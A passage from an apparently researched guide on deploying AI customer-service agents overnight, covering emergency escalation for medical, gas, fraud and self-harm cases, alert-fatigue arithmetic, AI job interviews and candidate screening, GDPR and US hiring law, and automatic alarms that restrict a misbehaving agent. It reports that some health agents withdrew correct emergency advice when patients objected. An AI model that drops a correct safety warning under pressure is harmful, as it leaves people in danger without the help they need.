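| Chest pain, trouble breathing or another serious symptom | Tell the customer to call the emergency number | The ambulance service, through the customer; an on-call employee if the company's product may be the cause | Diagnosing the problem or saying that it can wait |
| Smell of gas | Tell the customer to leave, touch no switches or flames, and call the gas emergency line from outside | The gas emergency line, through the customer; the on-call engineer if the company runs the network | Helping the customer find or fix the leak |
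| Power cut | Check the fault records and ask whether anyone depends on medical equipment | The on-call employee if anyone does | Guessing when the power will return |
| Fraud in progress | Freeze the card or stop the payment | The on-call fraud team | Asking for a password or security code, or lifting the freeze |
| Threat of suicide or self-harm | Give the number of a crisis line and ask about immediate danger | The crisis line or ambulance service, through the customer; a trained on-call employee if the danger is immediate | Counselling the customer or ending the chat |

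The emergency message should be a fixed text that a person has checked in advance, because a model might get a phone number wrong or give one for another country. The customer should see it before the agent asks for a name or an order number. For gas leaks, even the trigger can be a simple rule that reacts to "smell gas". This will occasionally show the warning to someone who has no leak, but that does little harm.

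### Medical symptoms

An emergency may be hidden in an ordinary request. The owner of the broken coffee machine might mention, while asking for a refund, that it gave them a shock and their heart has been fluttering since. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of patient-facing health agents, even weak agents reliably escalated clear emergencies. They had more trouble when the urgency wasn't obvious, especially if the patient had asked for something non-clinical, such as a repeat prescription. The best agents asked two or three targeted questions before recommending a level of care. The weakest sometimes withdrew a correct escalation when the patient objected, so deployers should forbid agents to withdraw emergency advice.

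Researchers disagree about how often models miss less obvious emergencies. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested a consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January. The tool missed no emergencies in 128 responses about textbook cases, such as strokes. But in 33 of 64 responses (52%) about an asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Those 64 responses came from variants of only four written cases, and 28 of the 33 errors involved asthma. OpenAI told Pulse, a magazine for British GPs, that the study didn't reflect how people typically use the tool.

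*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six other models on the same four cases. The models missed 17% of the emergencies in the original exam format, 21% when they answered a patient-style message with a single letter, and 50% when they answered it in free text. Every free-text answer scored as a miss had recommended same-day care, which the scoring treated as less than an emergency. The 52% figure is therefore a poor guide to models in general. But vague timing is riskier at night, because someone told at 11 p.m. to see a doctor today may well wait until morning.

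Newer models still miss some emergencies. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, three models each gave 50 answers to high-risk questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 8% of its answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. People make such errors too. *Regional Virtual Acute Care Helpline in Singapore* judged a staffed helpline by whether callers later went to an emergency department, and found that staff had rated the urgency of 4.9% of calls too low and 39.6% too high. Those percentages cover all calls, not just emergencies, so they aren't directly comparable with the models' rates.

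### Studies of out-of-hours callers

Most of these tests used written cases. In *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026) found only four studies in which real patients had used automated triage. All four were of tools that followed fixed rules, not language models. The only out-of-hours study compared a Dutch app with nurses on the telephone. The app's advice wasn't urgent enough for 14 of 126 people (11%), though none had life-threatening symptoms.

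A much larger project tested recorded messages on Germany's 116117 medical line, which handles urgent problems around the clock. *Schnelle Identifizierung von Notfällen in der telefonischen Warteschleife* (Herrmann, Weidlich-Wichmann and colleagues, 2026) reports on 33,825 cases from 2024. A recording invited callers waiting in the queue to press 1 if they needed priority. One version asked whether they felt too ill to wait. The other asked up to six short questions about symptoms, such as whether the person was awake and breathing normally. The line's staff then assessed the urgency.

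The simple question identified 62.1% of very urgent cases and wrongly prioritised 38.7% of the others. The symptom questions identified 76.2% but wrongly prioritised 63%. The project had aimed to identify at least 95% of very urgent cases and wrongly prioritise at most 10% of the others, targets that Herrmann and colleagues now call unrealistic. Errors were more common at weekends and among older people. Employees eventually spoke to the callers on this line, but a company that used the same questions during unstaffed hours would have nobody to correct the errors. The project's planned next step is an AI voice agent.

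Language models may do better, but there is very little evidence from out-of-hours care. EurOOHnet's *Abstract Booklet* (2026), from a European research network on out-of-hours care, includes a test of ChatGPT-5.2 on written records of 20 chest-pain calls. The model gave a high-urgency rating to 9 of the 10 patients who had a major event and 4 of the 10 who did not. The Dutch triage standard had given that rating to 7 and 2 patients, respectively. Each difference is only two patients and could easily be due to chance.

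The booklet also describes a randomised study of 1,298 people in the UK, who used either a language model or their usual sources to decide what care a fictional patient needed. The models identified relevant conditions in over 90% of cases when researchers queried them directly. But people using the models chose the right level of care no more often than people using their usual sources, partly because they left out information or didn't recognise a correct suggestion. The models are now old, but people still leave out information, and a short instruction to call an ambulance is harder to overlook than a paragraph of possible explanations.

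A health service that wants its agent to grade urgency can have it follow the guidelines that nurses use. In *ALLMTS*, Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026) found that models overestimated the urgency of up to half of cases when asked directly, but of at most 2% when they had to select a guideline and work through its questions. Other companies can avoid grading, since a shop's agent, for example, only has to notice that a symptom might be serious and give the emergency number.

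### Fraud in progress

In fraud cases, the company may be able to stop the harm itself. A bank's agent can freeze a stolen card at once, but it also has to work out which cases need the on-call fraud team. *Helping Customers in Distress*, by researchers at the British bank NatWest, describes an agent that questions customers, classifies their cases as fraud, scam, dispute or inconclusive, and directs them to the right team. Another agent looks for signs that the customer is vulnerable or wants to leave the chat, and can refer them to a specialist phone line, which must be staffed at night to be of use then.

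The researchers had no labelled chats to test the agent on, so they made "digital twins", customers played by language models using transcripts of real phone calls and past case records. Running on GPT-5, the agent was 30.6% more accurate than the bank's old phone menu on about 3,000 simulated cases. With other models, the gain was between 20.0% and 28.4%. When the bank's experts played the customers, it was 16.0%. The two tests may not have used the same models or cases, but the smaller gain with people suggests that simulated customers were easier. The paper doesn't give exact accuracy figures for either system.

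Precision and recall for handoffs were both above 90% on prepared trigger phrases, which shows that the agent recognises the kinds of wording the researchers anticipated. But a customer who is being scammed may say something quite different, since scammers often coach victims on what to tell their bank, and a frightened person may type only "please hurry".

Overall accuracy also doesn't show which mistakes matter overnight. Mistaking a dispute for fraud wakes an employee unnecessarily, but if the agent mistakes a scam for a dispute, the case may wait until morning while the customer sends more money. A bank should therefore measure each type of error separately before using such an agent at night. It should also change the guardrail that blocks messages that aren't in English, so that a customer reporting a theft in Polish at 2 a.m. at least gets a translated message with a number to call.

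### Threats of self-harm

Customers sometimes mention suicide to a company's AI agent, for example when a borrower writes at 3 a.m. that the debt won't matter much longer. Most studies of how chatbots respond to such messages test general chatbots or mental health apps, so they apply only indirectly to company agents. A lender's agent usually has instructions to discuss only the lender's business, so it could reply with a repayment plan.

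Chatbots' first replies to explicit disclosures of distress seem to have improved. Wroclaw Medical University's *AI in Mental Health Crisis* describes an earlier test in which none of 29 mental health apps responded adequately to a series of increasingly alarming messages. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, run in September. The first reply referred the user to outside help in 99.7% of them.

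The scripted user then declined that help up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending it through an average of 0.01 refusals, and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. In all five pairs of consecutive versions, the newer chatbot stopped recommending help sooner. But persistence alone is a poor measure of safety. The Claude models asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply after a refusal, while Gemini mostly repeated its referral and rarely asked about safety once the user had changed the subject. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what made seeking it hard. A company's agent could ask that, and offer a text service to someone who can't face a phone call.

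Indirect disclosures are harder to recognise. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 2,046 messages and found that all five handled ambiguous signs of a crisis poorly. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found that the chatbots underestimated the urgency of 23 of 415 psychiatric emergencies (5.5%). In these cases, the chatbots often recognised that the person was deteriorating but did not treat the case as an emergency without a more familiar sign, such as a stated intention to die. They reported high confidence in all 23 errors, so a rule that escalates only when the model is unsure would have caught none of them. The messages were unusually informative, with a median length of 564 words.

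Irrelevant details can also keep a safeguard from triggering. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health versions of a message from a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. It showed a crisis-line banner for all 16 versions that described only his symptoms and history, but for none of the 16 that added normal test results. A deployer should therefore test its crisis trigger on messages that also contain order numbers, complaints and other routine details.

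No agreed standard exists for what the agent should do after the first reply, and *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026) notes that the mental health field lacks consensus too. In an interview with Psychiatric Times (2025), a specialist, Dr Whiteside, recommends that a chatbot first gauge the urgency, offer to connect someone in acute danger to the US crisis line 988, and keep reminding them that it is a machine. This seems sensible for a company's agent as well. An on-call employee without training should not have to counsel the customer either, so the company should arrange in advance for someone who can.

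### When most alerts are false

Emergencies are rare in most companies' conversations, so even a good detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 contacts are emergencies, and the detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the other contacts. It would catch about 9.5 emergencies and raise about 100 false alarms, so about one alert in twelve would be real.

At 400 conversations a night, those contacts would arrive over 25 nights. The on-call employee would get four or five alerts a night, but a real one only every two or three nights. People who get many false alarms tend to stop responding to alerts, a problem known as alert fatigue. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) notes that alert fatigue has often limited the benefits of monitoring patients at home. If the employee sleeps through or dismisses one alert in five, the share of emergencies that reach a person falls from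 95% to 76%. A detector that caught only 80% of emergencies would do better if it raised few enough false alarms for the employee to answer every alert.

The agent can send fewer alerts by asking a short question before it wakes anyone, such as "Is anyone in danger right now?" Suppose customers confirm 98% of the real emergencies the detector caught, and their answers rule out 90% of the false alarms. The table compares this arrangement with others over the same 25 nights.

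| Arrangement | Emergencies passed on | False alarms passed on | Alerts per night | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 9.5 | 100 | 4.4 | 1 in 12 |
| Detector and a good question | 9.3 | 10 | 0.8 | About half |
| More sensitive detector and a good question | 9.7 | 50 | 2.4 | 1 in 6 |
| Detector and a question as weak as the German symptom questions | 7.2 | 63 | 2.8 | 1 in 10 |

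The more sensitive detector in the third row has 99% recall and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary contacts. If the agent asks a good question after each flag, this detector catches more emergencies than the original detector alone and wakes the employee about half as often. But the agent also asks one customer in twenty about danger they hadn't mentioned.

If the question is weak, the company misses more than two real emergencies and the employee still gets mostly false alarms. Callers in the study by Herrmann and colleagues answered recorded questions on a keypad, and a language model could ask something more specific to the customer's message. But the company has to test how well the question works, because if it only assumes the 98% figure, it could miss a serious number of emergencies without knowing it.

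Short answers on the phone can be hard to interpret. *Does the Voice Matter?* (2026) studied calls to a clinical voice agent and found that about 59% of patients' turns were one or two words long. Five models that read only the transcript flagged 3 or 4 of 39 one-word replies from frustrated patients. The study concerns frustration, but a flat "fine" is just as hard to interpret after a question about safety. The agent should ask again in a way that needs a fuller answer, and send the alert if the customer stops responding. It should give the customer the emergency number before asking about safety, because doing so doesn't wake anyone.

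Real emergencies may also be more common at night. In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, nurses on a telephone line gave the highest urgency rating to 20.6% of evening and night calls and 14.4% of other calls. If a company had 20 emergencies in 10,000 contacts instead of 10, about one in six of the original detector's alerts would be correct.

Few companies have enough real emergencies to measure an agent's recall, the share of emergencies it catches. As with the refunds, decent evidence of 95% recall takes about 60 correct results in a row, which would take 150 nights at one emergency per thousand contacts. Companies can therefore hardly avoid testing with simulated emergencies, despite their weaknesses, and employees should write some of them without seeing the trigger phrases.

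### When nobody answers the alert

Suppose the system contacts one on-call employee and, after five minutes without an answer, a second. If each has a 90% chance of answering within five minutes, independently of the other, there is a 1% chance (0.1 × 0.1) that nobody has answered after ten minutes. At 0.8 alerts a night, this would happen about three times a year, and about half of those alerts would be real.

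But the two employees may fail to answer for the same reason. Both are likely to be asleep at 4 a.m. They may use the same alert app or mobile network, and a storm that cuts off customers' electricity can cut off the employees' phones too. They may also have learned to ignore the system after the same false alarms.

Suppose a shared fault makes everyone unreachable for 2% of alerts, while each employee still answers 90% of alerts overall. The chance that neither of two employees answers rises from 1% to about 2.7%. Adding a third reduces it only to about 2.1%, and adding more on the same system can't bring it below 2%. If the first alert goes through an app, calling the second person by ordinary phone would help more. The company can also send a test alert at the start of each night and replace anyone who doesn't respond.

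The last step should work even if no employee answers. For a stolen card, the freeze stays in place until morning. For other emergencies, the agent should tell the customer that it has not reached anyone and repeat the emergency number, while the system calls an outside centre that is staffed all night. A person there can ring the customer back and decide whether to send help. The agent probably shouldn't call an ambulance by itself, because about half of its alerts would be false even if it asks a good question, and it may not know where the customer is.

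None of this should delay the customer's own call to emergency services. Ten minutes is a reasonable time to find an employee who can restore power to a house, but someone who can't breathe needs help much sooner.

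## Interviewing and screening job candidates out of hours

A job interview at 11 p.m. is rarely an emergency. If the agent only asks questions and stores the answers, a recruiter can correct most mistakes the next morning. The risk grows when the agent also scores candidates, because the scores can determine which candidates the recruiter sees.

### One candidate's night

Suppose a waiter comes home from a shift, applies for a customer service job at 10:40 p.m. and receives an invitation to interview a few minutes later. The interview in this example follows the procedure in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment.

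The invitation lets the waiter take the call straight away or choose another time. It is also the best place to offer a human interviewer and ask about disability adjustments, because the candidate hasn't yet said anything that counts towards the decision. At 11 p.m. the agent rings, introduces itself as an AI recruiter, and explains that a human recruiter will review the recording and make the final decision. It then covers up to 14 topics, including the commute, pay, previous jobs and a possible start date. The median AI interview in the experiment lasted 9.6 minutes.

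Jabarian and Henkel's agent only conducted the interviews. Recruiters did the scoring, using the transcript, the recording and a separate language and reasoning test. Many commercial agents also score candidates and use the scores to build a shortlist. The table shows who could still change the outcome if the agent interviewing the waiter did the same.

| Stage | Time | Who can still change the outcome |
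|---|---|---|
| Invitation | 10:45 p.m. | The candidate, by choosing a human interviewer or asking for an adjustment |
| Disclosure | 11:00 p.m. | The candidate, by stopping and asking for a person to call another day |
| Questions | 11:01 p.m. | The candidate, by correcting or adding to an answer |
| Score | 11:12 p.m. | Nobody until morning |
| Shortlist | 8:00 a.m. | A recruiter, if the list also shows candidates with low scores |
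| Decision | Later that week | A recruiter |

An automatic rejection at 11:15 p.m. would take away the recruiter's chance to step in, which is why rejections should wait for approval.

The shortlist needs the same care. Adecco Group's UK agent gives recruiters a shortlist each morning. It tells candidates at the start that it is an AI, and those who completed the exchange rated it 4.6 out of 5. Recruiters shape the agent's inputs, but Adecco did not explain in its announcement what happens to candidates left off the list, for whom a recruiter's review matters most.

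### What the hiring experiments found

Jabarian and Henkel's experiment ran from March to June 2025. The recruitment firm randomly assigned 60% of 67,056 eligible applications to an AI interviewer and 20% to a human one, and let the remaining 20% of applicants choose.

| Share of all applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received a job offer | 8.70% | 9.73% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% |
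| Still employed after one month | 4.62% | 5.42% |

The AI group received 12% more offers, or about one extra offer per hundred applications. A likely reason is that the agent asked more of the planned questions. It covered at least ten topics in half of its interviews, compared with a quarter for human recruiters. Recruiters knew which interviews the agent had conducted, and this could have affected their scores, but the extra hires stayed in their jobs. In the September 2026 revision of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel add that hired workers' productivity did not fall.

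The jobs were entry-level and the interviews were structured. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian says current voice agents probably suit high-volume, structured roles best. After the experiment, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the recruitment firm.

When applicants could choose, 78% picked the AI interviewer. Their choice was partly about time, because the online page told them that they could schedule an AI interview at their convenience but would have to fit a human interview around the recruiter's availability. The share choosing the AI was 82% among remote applicants and 69% among those who had come to a recruitment centre in person, so convenience probably explains some of the preference but not all of it. A fairer test of preference would offer both interviewers at the same times.

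The agent was available at all hours and reached applicants sooner, but they then waited longer for a decision. Among remote applicants who went on to start a job, the median time from application to first interview contact was about 8 hours with the AI and 12 hours with a human recruiter. The median time from that contact to an offer decision was 6.69 days after an AI interview and 2.58 days after a human one. A recruiter who has just spoken to an applicant can decide quickly, but one with a backlog of recordings has to review them first. An employer that adds night interviews without adding time to review them may only shift the delay from the interview to the decision.

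*Better Together* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI interview with a résumé screen. About 37,000 people had applied for a junior developer job at micro1, a company that sells an AI interviewer. The researchers randomly assigned 70% of them to the AI interview and 30% to the résumé screen, and recruiters chose 35 finalists from each group. Human interviewers who did not know which route a finalist had taken then passed 54% of the finalists from the AI interview and 34% of those from the résumé screen.

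That is 19 people against 12. The difference of 20 percentage points has a standard error of 12, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to an advantage of more than 40 points. Adjusting for the finalists' characteristics raised the estimate to 26 points. Two of the researchers also worked at micro1. In a larger comparison, five months later, candidates who had passed the AI interview were about six points more likely to report a new job than those with the best résumé scores. The AI route may well be better than a résumé screen, but the experiment did not compare it with a human first interview.

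### Do night interviews give different results?

None of these main results separates night interviews from day interviews, although many interviews on Ribbon's platform take place late in the evening or at night. Jabarian and Henkel's August 2025 paper describes the agent as available around the clock but gives no results by hour. Aka and colleagues' 70 finalists are too few to divide by hour.

Candidates could get better or worse results in an out-of-hours interview than in one during business hours. A candidate may be tired at midnight, or may whisper to avoid waking a child, which makes speech recognition harder. But the same candidate might do worse in a rushed call during a lunch break.

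An employer can compare its own day and night interview scores, but a simple comparison could mislead because people who choose midnight probably differ from those who choose noon. If night candidates get lower interview scores but do equally well on a standardised test taken on another day, the hour or the sound quality becomes a more likely explanation. The employer could also offer some night candidates a second interview in the daytime and see whether their scores change.

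### Why many candidates walk away

Surveys are less favourable to AI interviews than Jabarian and Henkel's experiment. Greenhouse's *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (2026) covers 2,950 active job seekers in the United States, the UK, Ireland, Germany and Australia. 38% of US respondents said they had left a hiring process because it included an AI interview, and another 12% said they would.

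In the experiment, by contrast, only 5% of AI interviews ended because the applicant did not want to talk to an AI. That figure is a share of interviews, whereas Greenhouse asked people whether they had ever left, and someone who applies for many jobs has many chances to leave. If candidates had each faced five AI interviews, with a 9% chance of leaving each time, about 38% would have left at least once. The experiment's figure also excludes applicants who never answered the call.

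The kind of interview also matters. According to HR Dive, the most common reason US candidates gave for leaving a hiring process was a pre-recorded video interview scored by AI with no person present. This was named by 33%, while 26% named a required AI-led interview. In a pre-recorded interview, such as the one Tim Millard did at 9:30 p.m., the candidate answers fixed questions on camera and nobody replies.

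Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, tested pre-recorded interviews on more than 3,000 applicants for real technology jobs in the US. About 85% of those who did not have to do an interview continued with their application, compared with about 68% of those asked to do a live online interview and about 40% of those asked to do a pre-recorded one. The live interview group had only 94 people, so its figure is less certain. Women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete the recording, and many of the best-qualified applicants dropped out. Candidates could record their answers whenever they liked, but that freedom didn't make up for what they disliked about the format. In a separate survey experiment, people expected more competition and less fairness from recorded interviews.

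Candidates also complain of hearing nothing after an AI interview. Greenhouse's *AI interviews in hiring* reports that 51% of US candidates who completed one had not received an outcome. This includes 38% who never heard back and 13% who were still waiting, some of whom may have got an answer later. Burleigh (2026), in *Nearly 4 in 10 job candidates have bailed on a hiring round*, points out that the report does not compare AI interviews with human interviewers, who also leave candidates without a reply.

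Many employers could improve matters by telling candidates more. Interview Query's *Greenhouse Says 63% of Job Seekers Have Faced AI Interviews* reports that 70% had not been clearly told about the AI beforehand, and 21% found out only after the interview had begun. Greenhouse also found that candidates were open to AI when they knew what to expect and could see that people oversaw it. Greenhouse sells hiring software, including a voice interviewer, so it benefits if employers blame poor use of AI rather than AI itself. But research on how people judge selection procedures is consistent with this finding. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, reports that applicants care about relevance to the job, a chance to show their ability, consistency, explanation and respectful treatment, among other things. An AI interviewer can be consistent at any hour,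 but the employer has to provide the explanation.

For a night interview, the explanation should include when a recruiter will review the recording and when the candidate will get an answer. If reviews take a week, the employer shouldn't promise one by the next morning.

### When something goes wrong and no recruiter is there

In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, the agent crashed or stalled in 7% of its interviews, and phone problems ended another 11%. Human recruiters lost about 10% of their calls to phone problems. At the experiment's rates, an employer running 40 AI interviews a night would lose about seven to technical failures and about two more because the candidate refused to talk to an AI. Voice agents have improved since 2025, but an employer should still expect some failures every night.

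If an interview breaks off during working hours, a recruiter can ring the candidate back. At night, the agent should save the answers so far and send a link that lets the candidate continue at once or on another day. It should mark the interview as unfinished and give it no score, because missing answers could otherwise count as poor ones in a ranking. If the second attempt also fails, the agent should pass the case to a named recruiter for a callback.

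Misheard speech is harder to notice because the interview appears to have gone well. If a candidate says "fifteen months" of experience and the transcript records "fifty", the candidate and the agent may both miss the error. Bogavelli and colleagues' tests of voice agents showed that accents and background noise make such errors more likely. The agent can read back facts that affect eligibility, such as dates and licences, and the employer can send candidates the transcript to correct. Recruiters also need the recording so that they can check the transcript against it.

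Candidates also ask about the job. The waiter, for example, might need to know whether the shift ends in time for the last bus. If the answer is in the knowledge base, the agent can give it. Otherwise it should record the question for a recruiter to answer before the candidate has to accept or refuse anything. It must not guess, because someone might give up another job because of a wrong answer. Applicants in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment asked the AI fewer questions than they asked human recruiters. In human interviews, applicants who asked more questions were less likely to get an offer, so a recruiter reading the transcript should take care not to mark the waiter down for asking about the bus.

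### Requests for a disability adjustment

A deaf candidate may need captions or an interpreter. Someone who stammers may need an agent that waits through long pauses, and someone with dyslexia may want to read the questions beforehand. The agent can safely make some changes on its own, such as allowing more time, repeating questions or switching from speech to text. It shouldn't refuse a request, ask for medical proof or decide whether someone qualifies.

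If a candidate's request needs a person to handle it, the agent should stop the interview, keep the candidate's place and extend any deadline. The candidate should not have to struggle through the standard interview in the meantime, because the resulting score might stay in the file. The employer should also not share the request with the scoring model.

In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union and other lawyers filed a complaint with Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission against the software company Intuit and HireVue, which supplies video interviews. Their client, a deaf Indigenous woman who worked at Intuit, had applied for a promotion. According to the complaint, she asked for human captioning because she expected the automated interview to be inaccessible, and Intuit refused. She didn't get the promotion, and the feedback advised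 her to practise active listening.

Both companies rejected the allegations. Intuit said that it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants, and HireVue said that Intuit had not used its AI-based assessment in this interview. The federal commission keeps such complaints confidential while it investigates, so the public record consists mostly of the two sides' statements. The complaint doesn't concern a night interview, and an employee was available to consider her request. During unstaffed hours, a candidate with the same need would not get an answer until morning, so the invitation should ask whether candidates need accommodations.

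### When human review only confirms a score

"A human makes the final decision" can describe two different arrangements. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), a survey experiment with about 1,900 participants, treats them as separate conditions. In one, the AI makes a suggestion about a candidate and a person decides. In the other, the AI screens candidates first and a person decides among those who remain. Even a recruiter who carefully reviews everyone who remains has no influence over the candidates the AI screened out, who may be the majority.

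In the AI route of Aka and colleagues' experiment, 5,560 people completed the AI interview and 286 of them met micro1's thresholds. Recruiters chose their finalists only from those 286, so the agent's ratings and fixed rules had removed 95% of the candidates before a recruiter made a choice.

Recruiters may follow an AI's scores even when they can see every candidate. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose between equally qualified candidates of different races for 16 kinds of job. Without AI advice, or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the advice favoured one race, they chose candidates of that race more often, and they followed severely biased advice about 90% of the time. The participants were not reviewing real applications. Experienced recruiters might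 be more sceptical of the advice, though a recruiter with 40 overnight interviews to review might be less so.

Time limits how much a recruiter can check. Forty interviews of 9.6 minutes each produce 6.4 hours of audio. A recruiter with an hour to review them can spend 90 seconds on each, which is enough to read a score and a summary but not to check whether either is right. According to SocialTalent's account of a WIRED report, recruiters often don't watch the footage that comes with an AI score.

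Jabarian and Henkel's recruiters, by contrast, relied less on the interview and more on the language test when the agent had conducted the interview. But their agent gave no score, so they had to form their own view. An employer whose agent does give a score can get part of this benefit by hiding it until the recruiter has written down a rating.

Human review can make a hiring decision worse if a recruiter overrules a good AI score on a hunch. Avery and colleagues compared a commercial AI tool's scores with professional recruiters' scores for the same interviews. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good at predicting applicants' employment and seniority a year later, and its shortlists included more women and more applicants from underrepresented racial minorities. Recruiters' impressions of the first answer affected how they judged later ones, and their scores varied with the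 time of day.

Review is most useful when the recruiter can find problems that the score doesn't show, such as a misheard answer, a dropped line, an adjustment that wasn't made or a criterion that has little to do with the job. To do this, the recruiter needs the recording, enough time, access to rejected candidates and permission to overrule the score. Because recruiters' judgement varies over the day, putting the morning's cases in random order may also help, so that the same kind of candidate isn't always last.

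Employers can check whether recruiters are really reviewing the AI's scores by giving them practice files with known errors. This is a better test than counting how often recruiters disagree with the AI, because they should usually agree with an accurate score. The review is probably real if a recruiter corrects nine out of ten wrong scores, but it mostly just adds a signature if the recruiter approves that many.

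### What European law requires

EU data protection law makes a similar distinction. Article 22 of the GDPR contains the right to human intervention, but it starts with a broader right not to be subject to serious decisions made solely by automated means. The law's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. An agent that interviews, scores and rejects the waiter by 11:15 p.m. fits this description.

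The article has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by other laws or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, candidates keep the right to obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. According to guidance from European data protection authorities, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

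In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend.

The case was about credit, but the reasoning seems to fit hiring scores well. If recruiters almost never invite anyone with a score below 60, a court could find that the scoring system made the decision, even though a recruiter confirmed the rejection the next morning. An employer would be in a stronger position if it could show that recruiters regularly look at low-scoring candidates and sometimes invite them.

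The EU's AI Act classes systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Employers who use one must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must tell candidates that the system is in use. The vendor must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to the tendency to trust it too much, and disregard its output. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The GDPR applies in the meantime.

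The AI Act does not require anyone to be on duty during a night interview, so an employer could comply by reviewing the interview the next day, as long as the candidate is not affected before then. Since February 2025, the act has also banned most systems that infer emotions at work from biometric data such as a person's face or voice, and European Commission guidance extends this ban to recruitment. According to SocialTalent, Ribbon's co-founder gave "enthusiasm" as an example of what an AI might score in a sales candidate. A system that judged enthusiasm from tone of voice could break the ban, while one that used only the candidate's words would probably fall outside it.

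### Mobley v. Workday and US state rules

In the best-known American case, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after more than a hundred unsuccessful applications to employers that used its hiring platform. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In July 2024, a federal judge in California treated this timing as support for the claim that software, not a person, had made the decision, and let the main discrimination claims continue.

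In May 2025, the judge preliminarily allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's software discriminated, and Workday denies that it did. A quick rejection at night doesn't prove discrimination, since the software may have applied a lawful rule, such as requiring a licence. But an employer that says people make its decisions will struggle to explain a rejection sent when no recruiter was working.

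Two Illinois laws can apply to night interviews. One requires employers that use AI to analyse video interviews to tell applicants beforehand, explain how the AI works and get their consent. An employer that relies solely on this analysis to choose candidates for an in-person interview must also report the candidates' race and ethnicity to the state. The other law, in force since January 2026, bans AI use that has a discriminatory effect in hiring and requires employers to disclose that they use AI. Neither law gives candidates a general right to have a person review the result.

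Since October 2025, California's civil rights rules have made clear that discrimination law covers automated hiring tools and that an employer may need to offer adjustments to candidates who take automated tests. Under separate privacy rules, larger businesses that use automated technology for hiring decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply with new duties on notice, access and opting out. A business can avoid some of these duties if the people involved in the decision know how to interpret the tool's output, examine it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who reviews 40 overnight interviews at 90 seconds per candidate would find it hard to meet that standard for all of them.

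## Monitoring the agent overnight and reviewing its work in the morning

Software has to monitor the agent overnight and restrict it when something looks wrong, even if nobody answers an alert. A fault that causes six wrong refunds an hour will have done most of its damage by 9 a.m., although a recruiter who checks last night's interviews at that time can still correct a bad score before it affects anyone. In the morning, employees look for the errors that the software missed.

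### What each alarm should do

An alarm can alert an employee, restrict what the agent can do or switch it off. The choice depends largely on how much harm a false alarm would do. An employee woken for nothing is more likely to ignore the next alert, and switching the agent off leaves every customer without help. Suspending one tool does much less harm, because the agent can still answer questions and prepare actions for approval.

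The shop's agent normally pays six refunds in a twelve-hour night. If they arrive at random, at least three will fall within the same clock hour on about one night in six, and at least four on about one night in 48. An alarm set to go off at four refunds in an hour will therefore seldom go off by chance. If a fault begins at 8 p.m. and causes six wrong refunds an hour, the alarm will go off after about 40 minutes, when the agent has paid out $320, well below the nightly cap of $720. Software can then suspend the refund tool without human approval, since a false alarm costs each honest customer only the $4 of delay.

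The other thresholds in the table are also examples, which a company would have to adjust to its own traffic.

| Signal | Alarm | Automatic response | Whom to alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund total | Four refunds in an hour | Suspend the refund tool and prepare refunds for approval | The morning team |
| Repeated answers | Five customers get the same policy statement, and the knowledge base has no such policy | Block the statement and offer a callback | The morning team |
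| Failed actions | A tool fails five times in a row | Stop using the tool and tell customers that the action has not happened | The on-call employee, if the tool handles urgent requests such as card freezes |
| Complaints | Three customers dispute the same answer | Block the answer | The on-call employee, if safety or large sums are at stake |
| No escalations | A test case doesn't reach the ticket system | Save cases in a second system | The on-call employee |
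| Serious breach | The agent reveals one customer's data to another | Switch the agent off | The on-call employee |

When no escalations arrive, it may be because nobody needs help or because the channel has broken. At 20 escalations a night, a three-hour block would pass without one by chance on about one night in 37, and a broken channel could lose five cases during that block. Software can check the channel sooner by posing as a customer once an hour, asking for a person and confirming that a ticket appears. The ticket needs a label that marks it as a test so that nobody tries to call the customer.

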